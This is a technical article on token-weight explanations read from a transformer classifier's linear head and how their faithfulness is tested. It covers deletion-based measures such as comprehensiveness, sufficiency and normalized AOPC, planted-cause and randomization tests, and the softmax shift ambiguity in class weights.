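# Token explanations read from the linear head of a transformer classifier, and how faithful they are

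## The linear head and the token readings taken from it

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of a text into a vector and use a mechanism called attention to combine information across the vectors. Engineers usually take a transformer already trained on a large body of text, add a small output layer called the linear head, and fine-tune the whole network by training it further on labelled examples. The linear head multiplies one vector by a separate weight vector for each class. A final step converts the resulting class scores, called logits, into probabilities.

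On its own, the linear head has the same form as a much older kind of model, in which each word has a fixed weight and the weights can be read as a list of the words that drive the predictions. A token-weight reading applies the same method to a transformer, using the head's weights to score the input's tokens, which are words or word fragments. But the vectors that reach a transformer's head no longer belong to single words, so the method needs a justification that it did not need for the older model.

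### A classifier with one weight per word

A bag-of-words linear classifier ignores word order. It stores one number for each word in its vocabulary and a constant, and its score for a text is the constant plus the numbers of the words in it. Suppose a review classifier has the constant 0.1 and the weights −1.4 for "dull", −0.1 for "plot", +2.0 for "superb" and +0.2 for "cast". For the text "dull plot, superb cast" the score is

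0.1 − 1.4 − 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 0.8

A score above zero means "positive", and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns 0.8 into a probability of 0.69.

The score depends on nothing else, so the weights explain the prediction exactly. Deleting "superb" lowers the score by 2.0, to −1.2, and the probability to 0.23, which flips the prediction. Deleting a single "superb" from any other text also lowers its score by 2.0. This is called an additive model because its score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each token. Additivity also makes the model crude. It gives "Superb plot, dull cast" the same score of 0.8, and it gives "not" the same weight whatever word it negates.

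### From tokens to logits

A transformer can tell those two reviews apart because it processes the words in combination. BERT, a 2018 transformer that researchers still use as a standard test case, illustrates the steps.

Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and adds a special classification token at the front. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. According to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, the vocabulary has 30,522 entries and each vector has 768 coordinates.

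The vectors pass through twelve layers of identical design. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write out the algebra of one layer, which begins with attention. For position i the layer computes a weight α_ij for every position j, and these weights are positive and sum to one. It multiplies each incoming vector x_j by a learned matrix W and adds the products in proportion to the weights:

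z_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j W + b

BERT runs twelve such operations in parallel, each with its own weights and matrix, and sums their outputs. Each operation sums over all positions, so z_i includes a contribution from every token in the text. This transfer between positions is called mixing. The weights α_ij depend on the input vectors, so a token with a large weight in one sentence may have a small weight in another.

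A residual connection then adds the layer's input back, giving x_i + z_i, which carries part of the earlier vector forward. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A second residual connection and normalization complete the layer.

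After the twelfth layer the model holds one vector per position, the final states h_1 to h_n. The head needs a single vector p. Pooling supplies it, by taking the final state of the first token, that of the last token, or the mean over all positions. For class c the head computes

logit_c = w_c · p + b_c

where w_c is the weight vector of the class, b_c a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up. With two classes the weight vectors contain 1,536 numbers in all, against some 23 million in the embedding table. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, describe the usual training recipe: the new classification layer starts from random values, and training then adjusts every parameter in the network along with it. The head's weights therefore get their meaning jointly with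 the layers beneath them.

### Heads that are not strictly linear

"Linear head" is a loose description of several common models, BERT among them. Between BERT's final state and its classification layer sits a further dense layer, the pooler, with a tanh function that squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. In the notation of Modarressi and colleagues, slightly simplified:

logits = tanh(h_1 W_pool + b_pool) W_cls + b_cls

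BERT's last-layer weights multiply the pooler's tanh outputs, which are in a different coordinate system from the final state. Taking the dot product of a last-layer weight vector with a final state or an embedding therefore mixes two coordinate systems. Passing the state or embedding through the pooler first fixes this, but the result is no longer additive, since the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs.

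Newer encoders (models like BERT that read the text in both directions) have the same complication. The classifier in Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* documentation can use either first-token or mean pooling, and by default it applies GELU, a nonlinear activation function. Microsoft's *Source code for DeBERTa.deberta.pooling* (2019) also includes an activation function in the pooler.

Strictly linear heads are easier to find on models designed to generate text. In vLLM, a program for running language models, the GPT-2 classifier applies one linear layer, named "score", to the last token's final state. A user in the forum thread *How does Llama For Sequence Classification determine what class corresponds to what* quotes documentation that also describes the classification head for Llama, Meta's family of language models, as a linear layer.

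### The vocabulary reading

One way to get words out of the head is to compare a class's weight vector with every embedding in the vocabulary. The vocabulary reading gives token v, with embedding e_v, the score

s_c(v) = w_c · e_v

and sorts the vocabulary by it. The outcome is one ranking per class, valid (if it is valid) for all texts at once, just like the weight list of a bag-of-words model.

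This is exactly right for a model that has no attention, feed-forward networks, normalization or position vectors, and whose pooling adds up the embeddings. Its logit for class c is b_c + Σ_i w_c · e_i, where e_i is the embedding of the token at position i, and the score s_c(v) is the bag-of-words weight of token v. The table shows the earlier example in this form, with invented two-dimensional embeddings and the weight vector w = (3, −1) for the class "positive".

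| Word | Embedding | w · e |
|---|---|---|
| dull | (−0.3, 0.5) | −1.4 |
| plot | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.1 |
| superb | (0.5, −0.5) | +2.0 |
| cast | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 |

The table also shows that a word's score depends on the whole dot product, so the largest coordinates of w can't be matched to particular words. In a bag-of-words model, each coordinate of the weight vector corresponds to one word. Here, four words share two coordinates, and every word has a value on both. "Plot" has a positive value on the coordinate with the large positive weight, but its score is still negative. BERT has nearly forty vocabulary entries for each of its 768 coordinates, so a single weight doesn't correspond to a particular token.

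The vocabulary reading could explain a real transformer's predictions only if a coordinate meant the same thing at the top of the network as in the embedding table, and each token's embedding reached the head with the same strength whatever the surrounding text. The first condition has some support in language models. GPT-2's word-predicting head shares its weights with the input embeddings, as Hugging Face documents, so pretraining relates final states to embeddings. However, it relates them to the embedding of the *next* token, so the state at "superb" need not resemble the embedding of "superb". A new classification head has no such tie to the embedding table. The second condition is not guaranteed either, because attention weights change from text to text and nothing in the architecture holds a token's influence constant.

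### The position reading

The alternative is to stay with one input and apply the head at every position instead of only to the pooled vector. For a strictly linear head the position reading of the token at position i is

r_c(i) = w_c · h_i + b_c

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) defines the reading for heads of any form and calls it logit attribution, or LogAt. LogAt runs each token's final state through the complete head and ranks the tokens by their logits for the class that the model predicted for the whole text. Using another class's logit gives scores for that class, and the sign of a score indicates whether the token counts for or against the class. The full method also multiplies the score by the norm of the token's input embedding, because embeddings with larger norms tend to belong to rarer and more informative words.

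Abbasi and colleagues base their case for the reading on the classification token. It enters the model with the same embedding every time, so any information in its final state about a particular text must have come through attention. They infer that this final state will resemble those of the tokens that mattered most, and that the head can measure the resemblance. They add that the residual connection dominates the output of an attention block, and conclude from this that final states keep the identity of their original tokens. However, the measurement they cite for this covers a single block and may not hold for a stack of twelve or more.

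A small change to the example shows what is at stake. Suppose attention adds half of the embedding of "dull" to the state at "plot", and leaves the other words alone. The state at "plot" becomes (−0.05, 0.65), and the dot product with w is −0.8 (leaving the constant aside), of which −0.7 came from "dull". If pooling adds up the states, the logit is now

0.1 − 1.4 − 0.8 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 0.1

Both readings still give "dull" a score of −1.4, but removing the word would change the logit by 2.1, to 2.2, because "dull" also affects the logit through its neighbour. The position scores add up to the logit, but each score is the contribution of a position, whose vector mixes information from several words.

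The position reading therefore assumes that each final state mainly represents its own token. If the model pools from the first or last token, the reading also assumes that a state which would produce a high logit if the head were applied to it belongs to a token that helped produce the actual logit. This further assumption is needed because the other final states never enter the logit directly and the head was never trained on them. Models that label every token separately, for example to find names of people and places, do not have this problem. In Hugging Face's version of BERT for such tasks, the trained model itself applies a linear layer to every final state.

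### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects how the model reaches its prediction, from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. A ranking with "superb" at the top for positive reviews would be plausible to anyone who knows English, even if the model had reached its prediction in some other way.

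Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because odd-looking explanations would warn them of errors, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. From cases like this, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality or human-provided correct labels. People cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that components reputed to be inherently interpretable should not be exempt from testing. This applies to the linear head, since its simple arithmetic is most of the appeal of reading explanations from it.

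Any method that scores the tokens of an input relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of one another. They report this as a working assumption of the field and do not endorse it. The bag-of-words classifier satisfies it by construction. The assumption fails in the modified example above, where deleting "dull" raises the logit by 2.1 and deleting "plot" raises it by 0.8, but deleting both raises it by 2.2 rather than the sum, 2.9. Abbasi and colleagues give a more natural example, a review that calls a film mediocre, "maybe even bad". Erasing either adjective alone may barely change the prediction, because the other one remains.

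Because this assumption is so strong, a strict demand for faithfulness would disqualify nearly every method. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the model, the task and the individual input. The degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as deleting the top-ranked tokens and recording how the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies depend on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

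### The established attribution methods

Most of the evidence about token-weight readings comes from comparing them with competing attribution methods, which score each input token by its contribution to one prediction. The usual attribution methods differ mainly in what they do to the network to measure that contribution.

Gradient times input takes the derivative of the logit with respect to a token's embedding, which measures how the logit responds to a tiny change in the embedding, and multiplies it by the embedding coordinate by coordinate. Summing the products gives a signed score. Some researchers, including Abbasi and colleagues, sum the absolute values instead, which loses the sign. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over many points on a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.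 With an exact integral in place of the average, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

LIME and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME removes random subsets of words, records the model's predictions for the altered texts, and fits a small linear model to those predictions. The weights of the linear model are the scores. SHAP scores each token by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the token is added to the tokens before it, taken over all orders in which the tokens could be added. Software has to approximate this average because the number of token subsets doubles with each extra token.

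Attention weights need the least extra computation, because the model already computes the α_ij. They measure how much each position draws on every other position, but they don't account for the vectors they multiply.

In vector decomposition, Modarressi and colleagues write every state in the network as a sum of vectors, one for each input token. They carry these vectors separately through all the layers and the head, so the token scores add up exactly to the logit. The position reading applies the head to the state at a token's position, while vector decomposition applies it to the part of the pooled state that came from that token, wherever attention moved it. How the logit is divided among the tokens depends on choices in the method. It replaces each nonlinear activation function with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for the actual input, and it uses a heuristic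 to divide the constant terms among the tokens. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so the scores leave out a token's influence on where attention goes.

Most of these differences disappear on the bag-of-words classifier. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with an empty text as the baseline, and SHAP with missing words deleted from the text all give "superb" +2.0 when applied to the score. On a transformer these methods can disagree, and there is no list of true word weights to check them against.

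## How the faithfulness of a token ranking is tested

The usual proxy for the faithfulness of a token ranking is a deletion test. Researchers remove or mask tokens in ranked order, rerun the model and measure how much its output changes. In other tests, they compare the explanation with a cause they planted, or scramble part of the model and check that the explanation changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

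DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two standard measures their usual form. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the top-ranked tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Removing the top-ranked word lowers the probability to 0.40, and keeping only that word gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good scores.

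Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on the chosen tokens, and sufficiency measures how closely those tokens alone reproduce it. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing "superb" may lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because "wonderful" still supports the prediction. "Superb" alone may give 0.85, so it scores well on sufficiency (0.05) but badly on comprehensiveness (0.02). In the phrase "not good", the word "not" has the opposite pattern. Removing it may lower the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.10, but "not" alone may give only 0.50, so it scores well on comprehensiveness (0.80) but badly on sufficiency (0.40).

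Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also diverge for real rankings. DeYoung and colleagues tested token rankings based on attention weight on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence implies the second. These rankings scored slightly better than random ones on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

Both measures depend on how many tokens count as "top-ranked". To avoid choosing a single number, DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

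AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without r_k)], for k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of cut-offs and r_k contains the tokens up to cut-off k, with nothing removed at k = 0. For sufficiency, p(r_k alone) replaces p(x without r_k). Suppose that in a 20-word review the five cut-offs remove 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words and lower the probability by 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75. The AOPC is 3.05/6, or 0.51. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) leaves out the k = 0 step and counts duplicate cut-offs once, which would give 2.55/4, or 0.64, for the same ranking of the same text. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the model is the same.

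The result also depends on whether the test uses probabilities or logits. The head's weights produce logits, but the standard measures use probabilities, which hardly change when the model is very confident. A ranking can therefore correctly order tokens by their effect on the logit and still score close to zero on comprehensiveness. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two redundant warning signs from a medical note lowers the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

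Sufficiency has another problem, even for the bag-of-words classifier. The classifier gave "dull plot, superb cast" a probability of 0.69. The word "superb" alone gives a score of 2.1 and a probability of 0.89, so sufficiency is −0.20. The ranking is exactly right, but its sufficiency is negative because the test removed "dull", which counted against the prediction. Since lower sufficiency is considered better, a ranking can score better by leaving out opposing evidence.

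In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) examined what sufficiency measures in trained models. They fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT and two small text generators on six datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label, and computed the sufficiency of the marked words. Good scores did not go with words that a model can easily learn to pick out, or with higher accuracy when training steers the model's attention towards the marked words. Both would be expected if sufficiency measured how informative those words are. They concluded that sufficiency captures the effect of the words left out, and proposed reading it as "contextual impact". On this reading, a value near zero means that the words left out have little net effect, though individual words may still matter, since one that raises the probability can cancel one that lowers it. The scores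 also depended on the model, since for the same marked words BERT's were positive overall and ModernBERT's were negative.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion tests run the model on texts unlike those it was trained on. Removing words produces ungrammatical sentences, and keeping only the top 5% of tokens may leave a single word. A change in the output might therefore be due more to the unusual input than to the loss of the removed words.

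In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject the usual form of this objection. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the tokens is clearly what caused the output to change. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and the designer's choices. They imagine a BERT trained to classify single words and tested by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation would then depend on the output for a lone mask, an input unlike any training example.

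Their remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs too, by adding a copy of each example with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the deletion scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points, because much of the original score had come from inputs that the ordinary model handled erratically. The remedy only works for models trained in this way, so it cannot fix a test of a classifier already in use.

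The random search samples sets of tokens, scores each with the deletion measure itself and keeps the best. Given the same number of model runs as LIME, typically 1,000, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some subset that drives the model's confidence to 0 or 1. A high score therefore shows that removing these tokens changes the output a great deal, but not necessarily that the model learned to rely on them.

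Another response is to damage the input less, with a test that keeps each token at random, with a probability equal to its score, and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) builds on this test and shows that it favours methods whose scores are high on average. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 60% of the tokens and one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20%, so the outputs differ even if both rank the tokens equally well. The paper corrects for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. A position reading consists of logits, which can be negative or greater than one, so it would have to be rescaled to fit this test, and the choice of scale would affect the result.

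Huang and Chan also run the test in two ways, to separate the effect of losing a token's content from the effect of the resulting change in attention. In one version, as in an ordinary deletion test, the model recomputes its attention weights after a token is removed. In the other, they hold the weights at their original values, so the output changes mainly because the token's content is missing.

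A third approach avoids damaged text by replacing the token, since a likely substitute leaves the text natural. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the probability of a language model's response over every token that could have stood in a given position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it there. The original token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with that token and this average. But fluent substitutes can introduce new evidence, and when Hase and colleagues tried such averaging on classifiers, with BERT supplying the substitutes, accuracy was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best of the simpler ways to remove a token.

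### Deleting and masking give different scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of attribution, argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, which may include what it means for a feature to be absent. A deletion test also has to define absence. The experimenter can remove the token, replace it with a mask token, set its embedding to zero, or block the other positions from attending to it.

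Hase and colleagues compared these options by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens at random and measuring how well BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, still classified the text. Masking and blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. Cutting tokens out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did on short film reviews, and zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking did. A likely reason is that both models learned to fill in masked positions during pretraining, so a mask already signals a missing word to them.

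Delaunay's audit found the opposite for "decision models", which return probabilities over a list of options in a single pass. The audited models are all fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5, a family of text generators for which the mask is an unfamiliar string. Delaunay scored the rankings of the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) on 100 inputs from e-SNLI and a set of synthetic emergency-room notes. The table gives the e-SNLI results for three rankings. Leave-one-out scores each word by the fall in probability when that word alone is missing, and KernelSHAP is a sampling approximation to SHAP.

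| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, deleting | Comprehensiveness, masking | Sufficiency, deleting | Sufficiency, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.260 | 0.383 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.277 | 0.394 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.528 | 0.511 |

Masking words instead of deleting them lowered the comprehensiveness of the real rankings and raised that of the random one, so KernelSHAP's lead over random fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Masking random words evidently disturbs this model more than deleting them does, and part of any score under masking comes from that disturbance. Every attribution method still beat the random ranking, but methods with close scores could switch order. On the emergency-room notes, LIME had the best comprehensiveness with deletion (0.464 against 0.453 for KernelSHAP), and KernelSHAP had the best with masking (0.426 against 0.406 for LIME).

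The audit's comparison used only one small model, and other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tried both operations on their four models and found similar sufficiency scores. But they were scoring words marked by people, and for the two text generators they used a random embedding instead of a mask. Neither operation is neutral for every model, so a difference between two rankings is more convincing if it appears with both.

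### Comparing scores between models

Even with the same operator and formula, the best possible score varies from model to model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two additive models of four features, each with the value 1. The first model has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The true ranking of each model's features is the order of its weights, from largest to smallest. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in output over the four steps of removing the features one at a time in that order. For the first model, the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second model scores higher because it depends mainly on one feature.

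Interactions between features also change the limits on the score. In a model that computes 0.7 · (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ or x₄), removing only one feature of a pair doesn't change the output, and no order of removal can score above 0.6. If "and" replaces "or", removing either feature eliminates the whole pair's contribution, and the best order scores 0.925.

Trained classifiers differ just as widely. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal on short Yelp reviews. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. The normalized AOPC places each score between the limits for the same model and input:

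normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

On both additive models, the true ranking now has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, since N tokens have N! orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used a beam search, which extends a few promising orders at a time. It took about a minute for a hundred tokens and ten minutes for 512. They compared raw and normalized results using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely. On long Yelp reviews, the correlation for sufficiency was 0.97 when they ranked attribution methods within a model, but 0.47 when they ranked models. In nine of their ten comparisons, normalization changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods. Raw scores are therefore usually adequate for comparing a position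 reading with integrated gradients on the same classifier, but they can't show that a new architecture has more faithful explanations than BERT, since the new model may just rely on fewer words.

Normalization does not solve the other problems. The search for the highest possible score uses the same damaged inputs, so the classifier's erratic behaviour on them can raise the maximum it finds. Edin and colleagues also repeat an objection from earlier work, that a deletion measure is itself an attribution method and may favour methods that resemble it. LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out all score tokens by removing them, so a test that removes tokens gives them an advantage over readings of the head, which remove nothing.

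Tokenization can also distort comparisons. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines DNA models with a test that replaces one letter at a time with a placeholder. It reports that masking 20 to 50 letters increased the number of input tokens by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67 for a model with multi-letter tokens, but did not change it for a model with one token per letter. The first model's score therefore reflects both the lost evidence and the new segmentation. The same can happen in text whenever an edit splits a word into different fragments.

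### Tests with a known answer

An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by planting the cause of a prediction. For a classifier, they insert an artificial word into the training texts so that its presence determines the label, then confirm that the trained model's predictions follow the word. A faithful ranking should put the planted word at the top.

Delaunay instead planted the cause in the instructions, which told the decision models to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Some of the 86 cases had one code word, some had two or three and needed only one of them to appear, and others required two together. The smallest model followed only 33.7% of the rules, so Delaunay scored the rankings only where a model had followed the rule. Otherwise, the test would penalize explanations for omitting a code word that had no effect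 on the classification.

With one code word, leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP all ranked it first every time. With three interchangeable code words, KernelSHAP still placed all of them in its top three, but leave-one-out placed only 64% of them there and LIME 57%, against 40% for a random ranking. Leave-one-out misses some because removing one code word leaves two others that keep the probability near 1. These cases also show that perfect rankings can have different comprehensiveness scores, since KernelSHAP ranked the code words perfectly in both but scored 0.731 with one code word and 0.618 with three.

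The method works only if the planted word causes the model's prediction. In the emergency-room notes, Delaunay also planted sentences describing serious symptoms, along with alarming but irrelevant ones about worried relatives. Leave-one-out placed more of its top words in the symptom sentences than KernelSHAP did (55% against 48%), although KernelSHAP had the better deletion scores. A pretrained model may use other words in the note, so agreement with the intended symptoms partly tests plausibility. Arbitrary code words largely remove that doubt, but a ranking that finds one conspicuous word may still fail to divide credit among many weak cues.

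The reverse experiment uses data in which no token or position can predict the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third used each of a set of punctuation marks once. The models scored at chance level, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) between 0.33 and 0.55. Six attribution methods each picked the most important token in every sequence. Without bias, these choices should have been spread evenly.

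On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. The study measures such patterns with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It compares runs with different random seeds, each method's pooled choices with an even spread, and each method with the other five. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the differences between seeds were larger than chance would produce. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, and models with more bias towards positions tended to have less towards particular tokens.

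Not all of these patterns are errors of the attribution methods. Pretraining and starting weights may make a model trained on random labels respond more to the first token or to full stops, and a method that reports this is describing the model correctly. The disagreement between methods is stronger evidence of error, because all six explained the same trained models. The experiment also suggests a simple control for token-weight readings, which is to compare the word list from a real classifier with lists from classifiers trained on random labels. Those classifiers also have a head with weights, so the vocabulary reading would still produce a complete ranking for them. The real classifier's list carries information about the task only if it differs from theirs.

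### Scrambling the weights

A randomization test replaces some of the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the ranking stays the same, it cannot depend on the trained values of those weights. This test is a kind of sanity check, and Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods.

A reading that multiplies by the head's weights will almost always pass a test that scrambles the head. In the earlier example of mixing, half of the embedding of "dull" had moved into the state at "plot". With w = (3, −1), the position scores were +2.0 for "superb", +0.2 for "cast", −0.8 for "plot" and −1.4 for "dull". Changing w to (−1, 3) changes them to −2.0, +1.0, +2.0 and +1.8. The order is almost reversed, so the reading passes. But −0.7 of the original −0.8 at "plot" came from "dull", and the test does not detect this. Passing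 shows that the scores depend on the head, which was already clear from the formula. It does not show whether each state represents its own token, or whether that token affected the prediction.

A failure would be more informative than a pass, because it could mean that the code has an error or that something other than the head dominates the scores. For example, the full NormXLogit score includes the embedding norm, which stays the same when the test scrambles the head, so tokens with large norms may keep extreme scores.

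Scrambling the layers beneath the head is a harder test. The position reading uses the final states, so its scores change. The vocabulary reading uses only the head's weights and the embedding table, so replacing all twelve transformer layers with random ones would ruin the model's predictions but leave this ranking unchanged. The vocabulary reading necessarily fails this test, because it gives the same explanation to any two models that share a head and an embedding table, however differently they classify. It could still describe a particular trained model well if training had aligned the head with the embeddings, but that would need separate evidence.

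### Rankings for one text and for all texts

The standard deletion test takes one text, removes the tokens ranked highest in that text and repeats this over a dataset. It suits the position reading. A vocabulary ranking implies that a word pushes towards a class wherever it occurs, so it needs a different test. The experimenter takes a highly ranked word v, finds the set D_v of test texts that contain it, deletes every occurrence and averages the change in the logit:

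effect_c(v) = (1/|D_v|) · Σ [logit_c(x) − logit_c(x without v)], over all x in D_v

Repeating this for many words gives a second ranking to compare with the first. In a bag-of-words model, the effect is the word's weight times its average number of occurrences per text, so the two rankings agree once each effect is divided by that number. In a transformer, the spread of the changes matters as much as their average. For example, "cheap" might raise the positive logit in reviews of budget hotels and lower it in reviews of furniture, so that the average is near zero and no single global score would describe either case.

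Averaging explanations of single texts does not replace this test. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026, *Behind the [MASK]*) studied BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. They computed integrated gradients for every token and averaged the scores by word, leaving out words with fewer than ten occurrences. They tested faithfulness on individual occurrences, because the same word can receive a different score in each transcript. For their main model, masking the highlighted tokens had weak or negative effects on the predicted probability of dementia. This result is evidence against the explanations of single transcripts, but it does not show what would happen if one word were removed from every transcript.

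The global test also has limited coverage, because many entries in BERT's vocabulary will be rare or absent in a test set of ordinary size. Some entries are word fragments, and deleting one leaves a broken word. The experimenter can test an absent word only by inserting it into existing texts, which again produces unusual inputs. Comparing each top-ranked word with random words of similar frequency helps separate the effect of the word from the effect of the edit.

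## What the head's weights can and cannot identify

A deletion test may show that a token-weight reading is wrong without showing why. Some errors arise because two classifiers can have different head weights and still give the same probabilities for every text. If a reading ranks words differently for two such classifiers, it depends on something that doesn't affect their predictions.

### Adding one vector to every class

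The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds the same number, v · p, to every logit. The factor exp(v · p) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. Leaving out the constants b_c:

exp(w_c · p + v · p) / Σ_k exp(w_k · p + v · p) = exp(w_c · p) / Σ_k exp(w_k · p)

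The film-review classifier from the earlier examples had a single weight vector, (3, −1). An equivalent two-class head has w = (1.5, −0.5) for "positive" and w = (−1.5, 0.5) for "negative", since the prediction depends only on the difference between the two logits. Adding v = (0, 3) to both gives (1.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, 3.5). The table shows the effect on the vocabulary reading.

| Word | "Positive" score before | "Positive" score after | Positive minus negative, before and after |
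|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.70 | 0.80 | −1.4 |
| plot | −0.05 | 1.15 | −0.1 |
| superb | 1.00 | −0.50 | 2.0 |
| cast | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.2 |

"Superb" drops from first place to last in the list for "positive", but no review's probability changes. "Dull plot, superb cast" still gets 0.69. The differences in the last column, which are the word weights of the original bag-of-words model, also stay the same.

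A class's own list is therefore arbitrary until someone fixes the shift. One way is to subtract the average weight vector of all classes from each class's weights, which is called centring. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume centred weights throughout their proofs for this reason. Another way is to subtract the weights of one rival class. The two methods rank tokens in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose "pleasant" scores 1.0 for positive, 0.8 for neutral and −1.8 for negative, and "superb" scores 0.9, −0.6 and −0.3. Both sets of scores average zero, so centring ranks "pleasant" slightly higher for positive. Against neutral alone, "superb" leads by 1.5 to 0.2. Centring compares positive with the average of all classes, while the second method compares it with a single rival, so researchers who publish a ranking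 should state which comparison they used.

The position reading has the same weakness. Shifting every class's weights by the same vector v adds v · h_i to the score at position i. This amount differs between positions, so it can change how the tokens of a text rank. LogAt has this problem because it uses the logit of a single class. Using differences between logits removes it.

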